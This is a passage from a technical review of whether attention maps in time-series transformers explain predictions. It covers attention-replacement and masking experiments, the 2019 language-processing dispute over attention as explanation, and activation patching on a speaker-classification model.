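- Fixed trainable attention lets training choose the weights, but then applies the same weights to every series.

If three patches have the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their value vectors, zero attention outputs 0, 0 and 0, identity attention outputs 0, 1 and 2, and uniform attention outputs 1, 1 and 1. A trainable attention matrix shared by all series can learn that the patch from a day earlier is usually useful, but it cannot adjust to an unusual event in one series. If this matrix forecasts as well as ordinary attention, the task doesn't require weights that adapt to each series.

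PatchTST can work without attention more easily than many designs because its final linear layer takes all the patches as input. With identity attention, the model processes each patch separately, and the final layer then combines the results with fixed weights. In iTransformer, zero or identity attention removes all links between channels, so the model forecasts each channel from its own past.

The paper lists these mean squared errors for PatchTST on forecasts of 96 steps:

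| Dataset | Learned | Identity | Zero | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| ETTm2 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |

The other three ETT datasets, like ETTh1, come from electricity transformers. On ETTh1, identity attention lowered the error by about 6%, far more than the variation between training runs. The paper also covers forecasts of 192, 336 and 720 steps, and identity attention did at least as well as learned attention in all 20 combinations of dataset and length. The errors of zero and identity attention never differed by more than 0.008, so the parameters that zero attention loses hardly mattered on these datasets.

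The electricity use and road traffic datasets, which have hundreds of channels, were partial exceptions. Zero attention made forecasts slightly less accurate on these datasets, while accuracy stayed stable with uniform and fixed trainable attention. Liang and colleagues show these results only in a chart, and their PatchTST tables omit fixed trainable attention.

They also lengthened PatchTST's patches until one patch covered the whole input. This left the model with a single token, which could attend only to itself, yet the error barely changed.

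### Identical tables for two models

The paper's tables for iTransformer match its tables for PatchTST digit for digit, including all 240 averages and their standard deviations. Two models that tokenize their input differently would not produce identical results, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and the iTransformer figures are unusable. No corrected version appears to be public.

The error also casts some doubt on the PatchTST figures, because nothing in the tables confirms which model produced them. In the paper's experiment with frozen embeddings, ordinary PatchTST has a forecast error of 0.383 on ETTh1 and 0.153 on Weather, instead of 0.404 and 0.162. The paper does not state the forecast length for that experiment, but a longer forecast would not explain the lower figures, because longer forecasts usually have larger errors.

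Identity attention has almost no advantage over this stronger baseline on ETTh1 or Weather, and it does worse on ETTh2 (0.290 against 0.277). The tables are therefore better evidence that PatchTST loses little accuracy without attention than that removing attention improves it. In the paper's opening example, PatchTST has the same error (0.277) with and without attention.

*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares versions of iTransformer with and without attention between channels, using a history of 720 steps. For 96-step forecasts, removing attention lowered the error from 0.135 to 0.130 on electricity use, from 0.159 to 0.153 on weather and from 0.363 to 0.359 on traffic. For 720-step forecasts, it raised the error slightly, from 0.201 to 0.205 on electricity use and from 0.326 to 0.328 on weather. In the electricity data,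 720 hourly steps cover 30 days of a client's use, so other clients' histories may add little. With a shorter history, attention between channels could matter more.

### When mixing matters but the weights do not

Timer, a forecasting model pre-trained on many series, gave Liang and colleagues a different result:

| Dataset | Learned | Uniform | Identity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |
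| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ETTh1 | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.382 | 0.393 |
| Weather | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.171 |

On traffic, replacing Timer's learned attention with uniform attention, which is a plain average over tokens, raised the error by 2%. Identity attention, which doesn't mix tokens, raised it by 13%. Timer therefore needs some way to mix tokens, but a plain average provides 83% of the improvement that learned attention makes over identity attention. That share is 91% on electricity use and a quarter on weather, where the whole improvement is small.

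The difference from PatchTST probably comes from the output stage. Timer predicts the next patch from the state of the latest one, so without attention to mix the patches, it can use only the latest patch. PatchTST's final layer takes every patch as input, even without attention. A fall in accuracy under zero or identity attention may therefore show only that a model has no other way to combine information from its tokens. Uniform attention is a more useful comparison for interpreting a map because it keeps the mixing but removes the pattern of bright and dark cells.

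Replacing attention in Lag-Llama, another pre-trained model, improved forecasts on some datasets and worsened them on others. Liang and colleagues scored its probabilistic forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (lower is better). Uniform attention improved the score from 0.118 to 0.069 on airline passengers but worsened it from 0.381 to 0.489 on solar power. Identity attention improved the score from 0.120 to 0.065 on hospital data but worsened it from 0.015 to 0.115 on exchange rates. The paper gives one score per case, with no spread across runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

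In Moirai, a third pre-trained model, fixed attention raised the normalised error on ETTh1 by about 2%, from 0.512 to 0.523. The paper reports no other dataset for Moirai.

### Retraining a model and disturbing a trained one

If a model trained without attention forecasts as well as an ordinary one, the task does not need attention, but the ordinary model may still use it. PatchTST, for example, could bring yesterday's peak into a forecast through an attention head or through its final layer. A version trained without attention has to use the final layer, while the ordinary version may use the head. If it does, its attention map would correctly show where the information came from. To find out whether a particular model uses its attention, a researcher has to change the attention after training and keep everything else the same.

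Liang and colleagues did this by replacing the attention map of a trained model with

A = (1 − α) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d + ε) + α/T

Here ε is random noise added to the scores, scaled to how much the scores vary, and α controls how much the result is blended with uniform attention, with all weights equal at α = 1. Increasing the noise or α did not noticeably harm the forecasts, but disturbing the feed-forward networks in a similar way seriously harmed them.

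Adding noise to the attention weights isn't quite comparable to adding it inside the feed-forward networks. However strong the noise, the attention weights stay positive and add up to 1, so a head still outputs an average of the model's own value vectors, whereas noise inside a feed-forward network can produce values that never occurred in training. The model's insensitivity to uniform weights is more relevant to attention maps, since it suggests that this model hardly used the differences between bright and dark cells.

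*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* makes a harsher change by setting the output of attention to zero in a trained PatchTST. This raised the error by 17.6% to 34.8% on ETTm1, weather, electricity and traffic, and by 11.4% on ETTm2 and exchange rates. Training PatchTST from scratch without attention removed 75% to 95% of that increase on six of the eight datasets. If zeroing attention raises the error by 30%, the retrained model's error would be only 1.5% to 7.5% higher than the original's. The trained PatchTST depended on its attention layers, even though a model trained without them could do almost as well.

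Both this result and the disturbance experiment by Liang and colleagues can be right, although they seem to contradict each other. If a head normally outputs about 1.1 and uniform attention changes that to 1, later layers trained on values near 1.1 would barely be affected. Zero attention gives those layers 0, which may be unlike any input they received in training. The model would then depend on the head's output but not on the exact weights behind it. Zeroing can also exaggerate how much useful information a component supplies, because some of the drop in accuracy comes from the unfamiliar input to later layers. Testing uniform and zero attention on the same trained PatchTST would show whether this explains the difference.

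A small change in average error can also hide large increases in a few test windows. If the learned weights matter in only 2% of windows and replacing them doubles the error there, the average rises by about 2%. Those windows may be the ones people most want explained, such as those containing a sudden fault. Plotting the change in error for each window would reveal them.

### A comparison with images

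The disturbance test can detect attention that a model uses, as it did in an image classifier. Liang and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches much as PatchTST divides a series, to sort small images into ten classes. Uniform attention in all eight layers cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%. Uniform attention in only the first four layers lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 45.6 in only the last four. They suggest that the early layers mainly build a description of each patch and that attention becomes important once those descriptions exist. Greater depth alone did not produce the same benefit in PatchTST and iTransformer, whose forecasts did not improve much when layers were added.

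They also removed the positional encodings from both trained models. PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142, but ViT's accuracy fell to 32.4%. PatchTST's final layer still distinguishes the patches by position, and the encodings evidently added nothing important to its attention. Attention may still have contributed to the predictions, because an attention head can compare the contents of patches without information about their positions.

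### The dispute over whether forecasting needs attention

Doubts about transformers for forecasting predate these tests. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared several of them with a one-layer linear model. According to *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025), a review, the linear model did better by 20% to 50% on several benchmarks. The transformers also did not improve, and sometimes got worse, when given a longer history. They were tested as whole models and treated each time step as a token, so attention was only one possible reason for their poor results.

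Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, blamed attention more directly. They built a simple linear forecasting problem that a transformer could in principle solve, and found that training did not reach the solution. To fix this, they kept attention but computed it between channels and changed the training method. When Liang and colleagues replaced SAMformer's attention with uniform weights, the root mean squared error fell from 0.645 to 0.642 on ETTh1 and rose from 1.118 to 1.133 on weather. The learned weights had at most a slight advantage, even with training designed to make attention work better.

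Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed self-attention between the input tokens but kept cross-attention, through which the forecast draws on the history. Changing one of the three cross-attention layers back to self-attention raised the error on electricity use from 0.126 to 0.128, and changing two raised it to 0.133. On ETTm1 the error only rose from 0.283 to 0.284. They therefore object only to self-attention, and their own model still produces an attention map from the forecast to the history.

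In *RAM*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) deleted the attention layer and kept the feed-forward, residual and normalisation layers. Accuracy fell somewhat, and they argued that attention brings too little benefit to justify its computation. Liang and colleagues attribute the fall to the lost parameters and say identity and uniform attention are therefore better tests. Their own PatchTST results give that explanation limited support, since zero attention, which also loses those parameters, did nearly as well as identity attention.

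*CombinationTS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, varying the training settings as well as the model. It tested different encoders under the same 600 sampled combinations of dataset, input length, forecast length, model size and learning rate. One was an "identity encoder", which passes the embedded series straight to the output stage. Unlike identity attention, it also removes the feed-forward networks.

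On ETTh1, the transformer encoder had an average error of 0.510, compared with 0.439 for the identity encoder. On electricity use, the transformer had the lower error, 0.178 compared with 0.189. The transformer did worse on ETTh1 partly because it was sensitive to the settings. For 96-step forecasts, its average error was about 16% higher than the identity encoder's, but the gap between their best runs was only about 2%. A replacement test that uses a single, poorly chosen configuration could make attention look harmful when the problem is mostly tuning.

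The datasets may also favour models without attention. Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, found that most of the accuracy on common benchmarks comes from each channel's own past, and little from other channels. They caution that these benchmarks are largely self-dependent and stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays fairly constant over time. A fixed rule for continuing each channel will do well on such data. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) identifies theoretical limits on what transformers can represent, compared with classical linear forecasters, when each value in a series is a weighted sum of a set number of earlier values plus noise.

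Attention can do better when the data contain other dependencies. In *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, Garcia and Remy (2026) simulated a few years of daily observations with known links across time and between series. Transformers that alternated between attention across time and attention between series could outperform linear regression with variable selection, boosted decision trees and MLPs. The study compared whole designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learned weights, but it is evidence that attention can sometimes improve forecasts.

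*Patch-Level Tokenization with CNN Encoders and Attention for Improved Transformer Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports a much larger effect within one model. A convolutional network turns each patch into a token, and self-attention then links the tokens. Removing the self-attention raised the error on a synthetic dataset from 0.098 to 0.547. This fits the suggestion that attention helps only when the patches are already well described. However, no version with uniform attention was tested, so the error may have risen because the model needs some way to mix tokens, as with Timer on traffic.

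### How far the results carry over to classification

Liang and colleagues tested forecasters and left time-series classification for future work. Forecasting often means continuing a level or a cycle, and a model can do this well with fixed weights for each position. A class label may instead depend on a short event that can happen at any time, such as an abnormal heartbeat. Adaptive weights could help find it, though a feed-forward network might also recognise the event from the patch that contains it.

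The effect of replacing attention also depends on the model's output stage. In TimeMIL, zero or identity attention would keep the input from reaching the class token, so accuracy would drop to chance whether or not the learned weights were informative. Uniform attention would be a fairer test because it would give the class token an average of the series.

GTN did not significantly outperform networks without attention, but attention does improve accuracy in CVTA, another time-series model. Neither result shows how much a trained classifier uses the particular weights in its attention map. For GTN on the vowel recordings, one direct test would be to set every weight in the trained channel-wise tower to 1/12 and count how many of the 370 test recordings are then assigned to a different speaker.

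## Do the most attended inputs change the prediction most?

In a masking test, researchers remove the most attended inputs or the largest attention weights and compare the effect on the prediction with that of removing random or barely attended ones. Replacing a whole attention map cannot show whether its high weights matter more than its low ones. The masking test became prominent in a 2019 dispute in language processing, and researchers have since applied it to time series.

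### The dispute in language processing

Most models in the dispute were simpler than a transformer. In these models, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and an output layer classifies the text from the sum. The attention map is therefore a single row with one weight per word.

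Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two properties they would expect attention weights to have if the weights explained the predictions. One was agreement with other measures of importance, so they compared the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and with the change in the output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

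For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so just over two thirds of word pairs had the same order under both measures. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that τ was lower with the original recurrent network because it mixes information between words before attention is applied. A weight on the vector for "waste" may then reflect information from anywhere in the review. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on, because the first layer has already mixed the inputs.

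The other property was that very different weights should give a different prediction. Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights within this limit. In one negative film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", but the score stayed at 0.01. Recognizing diabetes in hospital records was an exception. A few words are strong evidence in that task, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

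They also acknowledged that gradients and word deletion are not ground truth for importance. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and ranking these in an arbitrary order can lower τ even if the rankings agree on the few words that matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace inserted these weights by hand, separately for each text, instead of having a trained model compute them with parameters learned together with all its others. When a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number, there is a lot of freedom in choosing such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only possible one.

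In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal attention weights. On the diabetes records, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706. On two news datasets it hardly lowered accuracy, so they dropped those datasets from the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same objection applies to attention maps from forecasting models that do as well without learned attention.

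Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but differed widely on records of patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records.

In another test, they gave the trained weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. They also trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention, and passed those weights to the same simple network. Its F1 scores were:

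| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the label. The alternative weights worked much less well on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that attention can pick out relevant inputs, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because the test does not measure what the original model relied on.

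### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested trained text classifiers by setting an attention weight to zero, rescaling the others to add up to 1 and running the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. They deliberately chose an easy standard for attention to meet, testing only the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer and ignoring any earlier mixing of information between words.

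Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close in size. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the vast majority of cases, removing the largest weight did not change the predicted class. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts are redundant. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify the question.

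A short calculation shows what this kind of masking measures. Let o be the output of an attention head, and let one token have the weight α and the value vector v. After masking that token and rescaling the other weights, the output is (o − αv)/(1 − α), so the change is

o′ − o = α/(1 − α) · (o − v)

The effect is a factor that depends only on the weight, multiplied by the difference between the token's value vector v and the head's average o. The factor is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.053 for a weight of 0.05, so if the differences were equal in size, the more attended token would have 19 times the effect. That token has little effect only if v is close to o, as when the other tokens carry the same information, or if later layers do not use the difference.

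For this reason, a larger effect from removing the largest weight is only modest evidence that attention identifies the important inputs. In a more demanding test, Serrano and Smith removed weights in descending order until the predicted class changed. They compared this order with a random one and with an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mix words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

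### Measuring the importance of inputs directly

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded from the dispute that someone who wants to know which inputs mattered for a prediction should use a saliency method. Saliency methods are designed to measure the effect of inputs on the output, while attention is only one step in the computation between them.

Integrated gradients is a widely used saliency method, and several time-series studies compare attention with it. It starts from a neutral input b, for example a series of zeros, and moves in small steps to the actual input x. At each step it records how sensitive the model's output F is to each reading. The importance of reading i is

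IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

that is, the distance the reading has moved times its average gradient along the way. The importances of all the readings add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the two outputs.

Averaging along the path avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. Suppose an alarm score rises from 0 to 1 over the first degree above normal temperature and then stays at 1. At three degrees above normal, the gradient is zero, as if temperature were irrelevant. Integrated gradients, starting from the normal temperature, multiplies the three-degree rise by the average gradient of 1/3 and so attributes the whole alarm score of 1 to temperature. The result still depends on the neutral input, and a series of zeros may be unlike any series in the training data.

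Integrated gradients also takes longer than attention, which the model computes anyway, because it has to run the model many times. In one comparison on hourly transformer data, integrated gradients took 52 seconds and attention took 0.04 seconds.

### A forecasting model that fails the test

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) made that comparison in *NVExplain*, using MOMENT, a large pre-trained forecasting model, on four datasets. The model took 512 time steps as input and forecast the next 72. Each method ranked the latest 128 input steps, or lags, by importance.

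Li and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked lags with the channel's average over the dataset and ran the forecast again. A forecast step passes if it changes by at least a minimum percentage and by clearly more than it does when they replace random and lowest-ranked lags. The pass rate is the share of the 72 forecast steps that pass. They do not state how many lags they replaced, the thresholds for the two conditions, or which layers and heads supplied the attention weights.

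They also removed lags progressively, once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom, and averaged the change in the forecast each time. The last three columns of the table show these averages. The figures for the least attended lags are calculated from the paper's scores by subtraction.

| Dataset | Pass rate, attention | Pass rate, random ranking | Pass rate, integrated gradients | Change, most attended lags | Change, least attended lags | Change, random lags |
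|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 21.8% | 13.9% | 83.8% | 0.229 | 0.316 | 0.115 |
| Exchange rates | 13.3% | 17.3% | 83.8% | 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.056 |
| Influenza-like illness | 15.6% | 17.0% | 76.1% | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Weather | 54.2% | 7.4% | 48.5% | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |

On exchange rates and influenza, attention had a slightly lower pass rate than a random ranking. On three of the four datasets, removing the least attended lags changed the forecast more than removing the most attended ones, although the difference on weather was tiny. Weather was the only dataset where attention had a higher pass rate than integrated gradients.

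Removing the most attended lags always changed the forecast more than removing random ones, but so did removing the least attended lags. This is likely because neighbouring lags receive similar attention. The most and least attended lags would then include long unbroken stretches of the series, whereas random removal leaves short gaps that the model can fill from the readings on either side. A fairer control would remove random stretches of the same length.

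### Recent readings

Li and colleagues propose a method that measures how much MOMENT's internal representation changes each time the input window moves forward by one step. It passed on 99.1% of forecast steps for ETTh1, 88.9% for exchange rates, 67.1% for influenza and 96.3% for weather. According to the paper's formula, a lag's score is a running total of the changes in the representation, each multiplied by a positive number. The total can never fall because none of its terms is negative, so the method always ranks the lags in order of time, whatever the series contains. In the paper's example, recent lags score highest.

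The high pass rates may therefore mainly show that MOMENT depends on the latest readings. On ETTh1, removing lags from the top of this ranking changed the forecast by 0.442 on average, and removing them from the bottom changed it by 0.050. The figure for the least attended lags, 0.316, is closer to 0.442 than to 0.050, which suggests that MOMENT's attention gave low weights to many recent readings. This is a guess, because the paper does not show where in the history the attention weights fall. The results are also preliminary, have no measure of variation between runs, and come from researchers promoting their own method.

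An influenza model gives the opposite result, and recency may explain that as well. Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, forecast influenza-like illness for 12 weeks from 36 weeks of figures and news text. Attention connects the two, with figures attending to text in one direction and text attending to figures in the other. For each direction, they masked the three most attended weeks, three random weeks or the three least attended weeks, and measured the increase in mean squared error:

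| Direction | Most attended | Random | Least attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text attending to figures | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Figures attending to text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

Without masking, the model's error averaged 1.12 over ten training runs. When text attended to figures, masking the most attended weeks more than doubled that error. When figures attended to text, the increase was only about 3%, and masking the least attended weeks raised the error half as much as masking the most attended ones. The order of the three effects stayed the same when the researchers masked anything from one to 12 weeks.

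The large effect may not be strong support for the attention map, because ranking the weeks by date alone might have produced a similar increase. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the most attended weeks in that direction are overwhelmingly the latest ones. Recent weeks are informative for almost any forecaster, and this model also computes its forecast from the vector of the final week, which gives recent information an additional advantage.

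It is also unclear whether the researchers masked influenza figures or text. In the paper's equations for this direction, the text supplies the queries and the influenza figures supply the keys and values, so the attended weeks are weeks of figures, but an appendix describes them as weeks of text. If the test removed the latest influenza figures, a large increase in error would be unsurprising.

A simple control would be to mask the three latest weeks regardless of attention. If this raises the error as much as masking the three most attended weeks, the attention ranking is no better than recency at identifying the weeks that most affect the prediction. A more precise control would compare weeks of equal age. For example, researchers could mask the fifth week before the forecast in every test window and check whether the error rises more in windows where that week received a lot of attention.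 Neither study includes such a comparison.

### A model with one layer and one head

*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its model forecasts measurements that arrive at irregular times, such as blood tests in intensive care. For each variable, the model keeps only the latest value, the time since that measurement and the latest rate of change. A single-head attention layer then combines the latest values across variables, and a parallel one combines the rates of change. The forecast is the last measured value plus a correction from each layer.

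Joshi and Hauskrecht followed Serrano and Smith's procedure on the Physionet dataset, which has 37 variables. For each forecast, they set the three largest attention weights to zero in both attention layers and rescaled the rest. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, from a normal level of about 0.0023. Doing the same with the three smallest weights lowered the error by about 0.00001. They conclude that the attention weights are faithful to the prediction.

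Much of the contrast between masking the largest and the smallest weights follows from the arithmetic of masking. When several tokens are masked together, α in the formula becomes their total weight. In the paper's example of a patient with high lactate, the three largest weights add up to 0.495, which gives a factor of 0.98. The eight largest add up to 0.768, so the three smallest of the 37 weights can total at most 0.024, which gives a factor of 0.025. The factor is therefore at least 40 times larger for the most attended variables before their values are taken into account, and squaring the errors widens the gap. The paper doesn't compare them with three random variables or with the three that have the largest gradients, which would be harder tests to pass.

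Some of the increase may also come from combinations that were absent from training. For oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, a factor of about 130, while for the liver enzyme ALT it rose by less than half. The last measured value still enters the forecast outside the attention layers, so the forecast could have stayed near that value if masking had only removed useful information. The large oxygen saturation error suggests that the remaining weights produced a wrong correction.

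### What the weights in this model depend on

CVTA's equations also make its attention weights independent of the measured values. The query for each variable is a learned vector that is the same for every patient. The keys depend on how long ago each variable was measured, how far ahead the forecast is, and whether a previous value or rate of change exists. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore have identical attention maps for the same forecast horizon, even if one is much sicker than the other.

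The map can show which variables the model generally uses to forecast lactate when the measurements are of a certain age, but not surface similarity between readings, because the attention layers never compare readings. In the example, bicarbonate received the largest weight, 0.22, which Joshi and Hauskrecht explain by its role in buffering acid. This is plausible as a general relationship between bicarbonate and lactate. But the weight is not a response to this patient's dangerous lactate level, since a normal level measured at the same times would have produced the same map.

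In another experiment, Joshi and Hauskrecht set all the elapsed times to zero to measure how much timing contributes. Elapsed times enter the model only through the keys, so this leaves the attention weights almost fixed across patients for a given forecast length. The error rose by 6.6% on Physionet and 3.9% on another intensive-care dataset, MIMIC-III, but by 69% on a dataset with readings timed to the second. So on the two intensive-care datasets, most of the accuracy came from a nearly fixed pattern of links between variables.

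Attention in some form does seem to help. On Physionet, a feed-forward network with the same inputs had a lowest error of 0.269, compared with 0.226 for CVTA (both in hundredths). However, when all variables shared one embedding, the attention model's error rose to 0.494, well above the feed-forward network's. CVTA's advantage therefore depends on giving each variable its own embedding as well as on attention.

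### Faithfulness and plausibility on patient records

Most masking studies measure only faithfulness. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures both faithfulness and plausibility on the same models. The models read 48 hours of intensive-care records and predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than seven days.

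To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced each of the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other measurement of the same variable, which keeps the record realistic, and averaged the change in the prediction. To measure plausibility, they used an established score of organ failure to mark clinically severe measurements, then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen severe measurement ranks above a randomly chosen other one. Random ranking would score 0.5.

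| Model | Faithfulness, attention | Faithfulness, integrated gradients | Plausibility, attention | Plausibility, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with values sorted into bins | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.570 | 0.545 |
| The same transformer with pre-training | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.539 | 0.549 |
| HyMaTE, a hybrid with a transformer | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.554 | 0.596 |
| STraTS, a transformer for irregular data | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.551 | 0.577 |

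A random ranking scored between 0.002 and 0.007 for faithfulness, so attention was better than chance on all four models. Integrated gradients scored higher than attention on three of them, by a factor of about four on STraTS but only slightly on the transformer without pre-training. When that transformer predicted death, attention scored higher, at 0.100 compared with 0.086. When Yeo and colleagues applied the model to a separate group of later patients, attention kept nearly the same score, while integrated gradients fell to 0.045. Their method, which learns a dictionary of clinical patterns from the model's internal state, had the highest faithfulness on four of the five models they tested.

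Pre-training reduced the faithfulness of attention by almost two thirds and that of integrated gradients by only 15%, even though the architecture stayed the same. A masking result for one trained model therefore may not hold for another with the same architecture.

The plausibility of attention hardly reflects these differences. HyMaTE and STraTS have almost the same plausibility score, but attention is three times as faithful in HyMaTE. The mismatch between plausibility and faithfulness is even clearer for WinIT, a method that measures the effect of removing a variable over a window of time. On the transformer without pre-training, WinIT was slightly more plausible than attention, at 0.578, but less than half as faithful, at 0.020. A doctor who judged the two rankings by how well they matched severe measurements would have preferred WinIT's, even though it was less faithful to the model.

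### Why the results differ

One reason for the disagreement is the depth of the attention layers. In CVTA, the attention layer reads the variables before they are mixed, so a weight on bicarbonate applies only to bicarbonate. In MOMENT, most layers attend to vectors that earlier layers have mixed, and Jain and Wallace's comparison suggests how much this mixing can weaken the link between weights and inputs.

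Averaging over heads can make the ranking worse. Suppose one head gives three patches the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first and third patches then both average 0.45. If the second head's output is close to zero, the third patch hardly matters to the forecast, but the averaged map doesn't show this. CVTA avoids this problem because it has one head for each type of information.

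Masking an attention weight also has a different effect from masking an input. Setting a weight to zero closes one path from a token to the output, but the token's information can still travel through the residual connection, other heads and other layers. Replacing the input removes that information from every path. In PatchTST, the final layer reads every patch directly, so the latest patch could dominate the forecast even if no other patch attended to it. Masking the attention it receives would then change almost nothing, while replacing its readings would change the forecast a lot. In any model with such an output layer, the least attended inputs could be the most important.

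The result also depends on the value that replaces an input. Li and colleagues warn that careless changes can break the continuity and seasonal pattern of a series, but their test replaces lags with the average of the dataset. If an exchange rate has been far above its average for months, this creates a sudden drop, and the forecast changes partly in response to it. Such a test may also favour integrated gradients, because that method also measures the effect of moving from a neutral value to the actual one.

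The nearest-measurement method of Yeo and colleagues avoids sudden drops, but it can hide an important input. Neighbouring readings in a time series are often nearly identical, so removing one may have no effect. If a patient's heart rate is 140 at noon and 139 five minutes later, replacing one reading with the other barely changes the record, however much the model relies on heart rate. Masking longer stretches reduces this problem but makes the input less natural.

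None of these time-series studies reports masking both the attention weights and the inputs of the same model, which would show how much their results depend on the method. In the pump-house example, a researcher could set the weight from the casing sensor to the wall sensor to zero and, in a separate test, replace the wall readings with readings from another day of similar weather. If both changes alter the forecast, the model probably uses the wall sensor through that weight. If only replacing the readings alters it, the model uses the sensor by another route, and the bright cell in the attention map doesn't explain the sensor's effect on the forecast.

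## Methods that correct or replace the raw attention map

Activation patching replaces information inside a model with information from another input, rather than removing it as masking does. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores an internal value, such as the output of an attention head. They then run the model on a second input, overwrite the same value with the stored one, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The change in the prediction measures the effect of the swap. Because the stored value comes from a real input, it is more likely than a zero or an average to resemble the values that later layers received in training.

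### Repairing a misclassified recording

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applied patching to a transformer trained on the same vowel recordings as GTN. The model has three convolutional layers followed by three transformer layers with eight heads each. Each token represents one of 25 frames, but the convolutions have already mixed in all 12 channels and up to four frames on either side. After the transformer layers, the model takes the maximum of each feature over time and identifies the speaker from these values. It misclassified 9 of the 370 test recordings.

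Kalnāre and colleagues paired two recordings of the same man. The model gave him a probability of almost 1 in the first recording and 0.107 in the second. Copying the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer from the first recording into the second raised the probability by 0.89, to almost 1. The gains for the second and third layers were 0.87 and 0.82. For a pair of recordings of another man, where the starting probability was 0.185, the gains for the three layers were 0.67, 0.41 and 0.55.

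They also copied one head at a time. In the first layer, this changed the probability as follows:

| Head | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| 4 | +0.54 | +0.09 |
| 5 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| 6 | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| 7 | +0.58 | +0.12 |

In the first pair, head 6 raised the probability to 0.787. According to the paper's text, four other heads also raised it above 0.78, but the gains in the paper's heat map correspond to probabilities between 0.51 and 0.69. No head in the later layers raised the probability by more than 0.18 in either pair.

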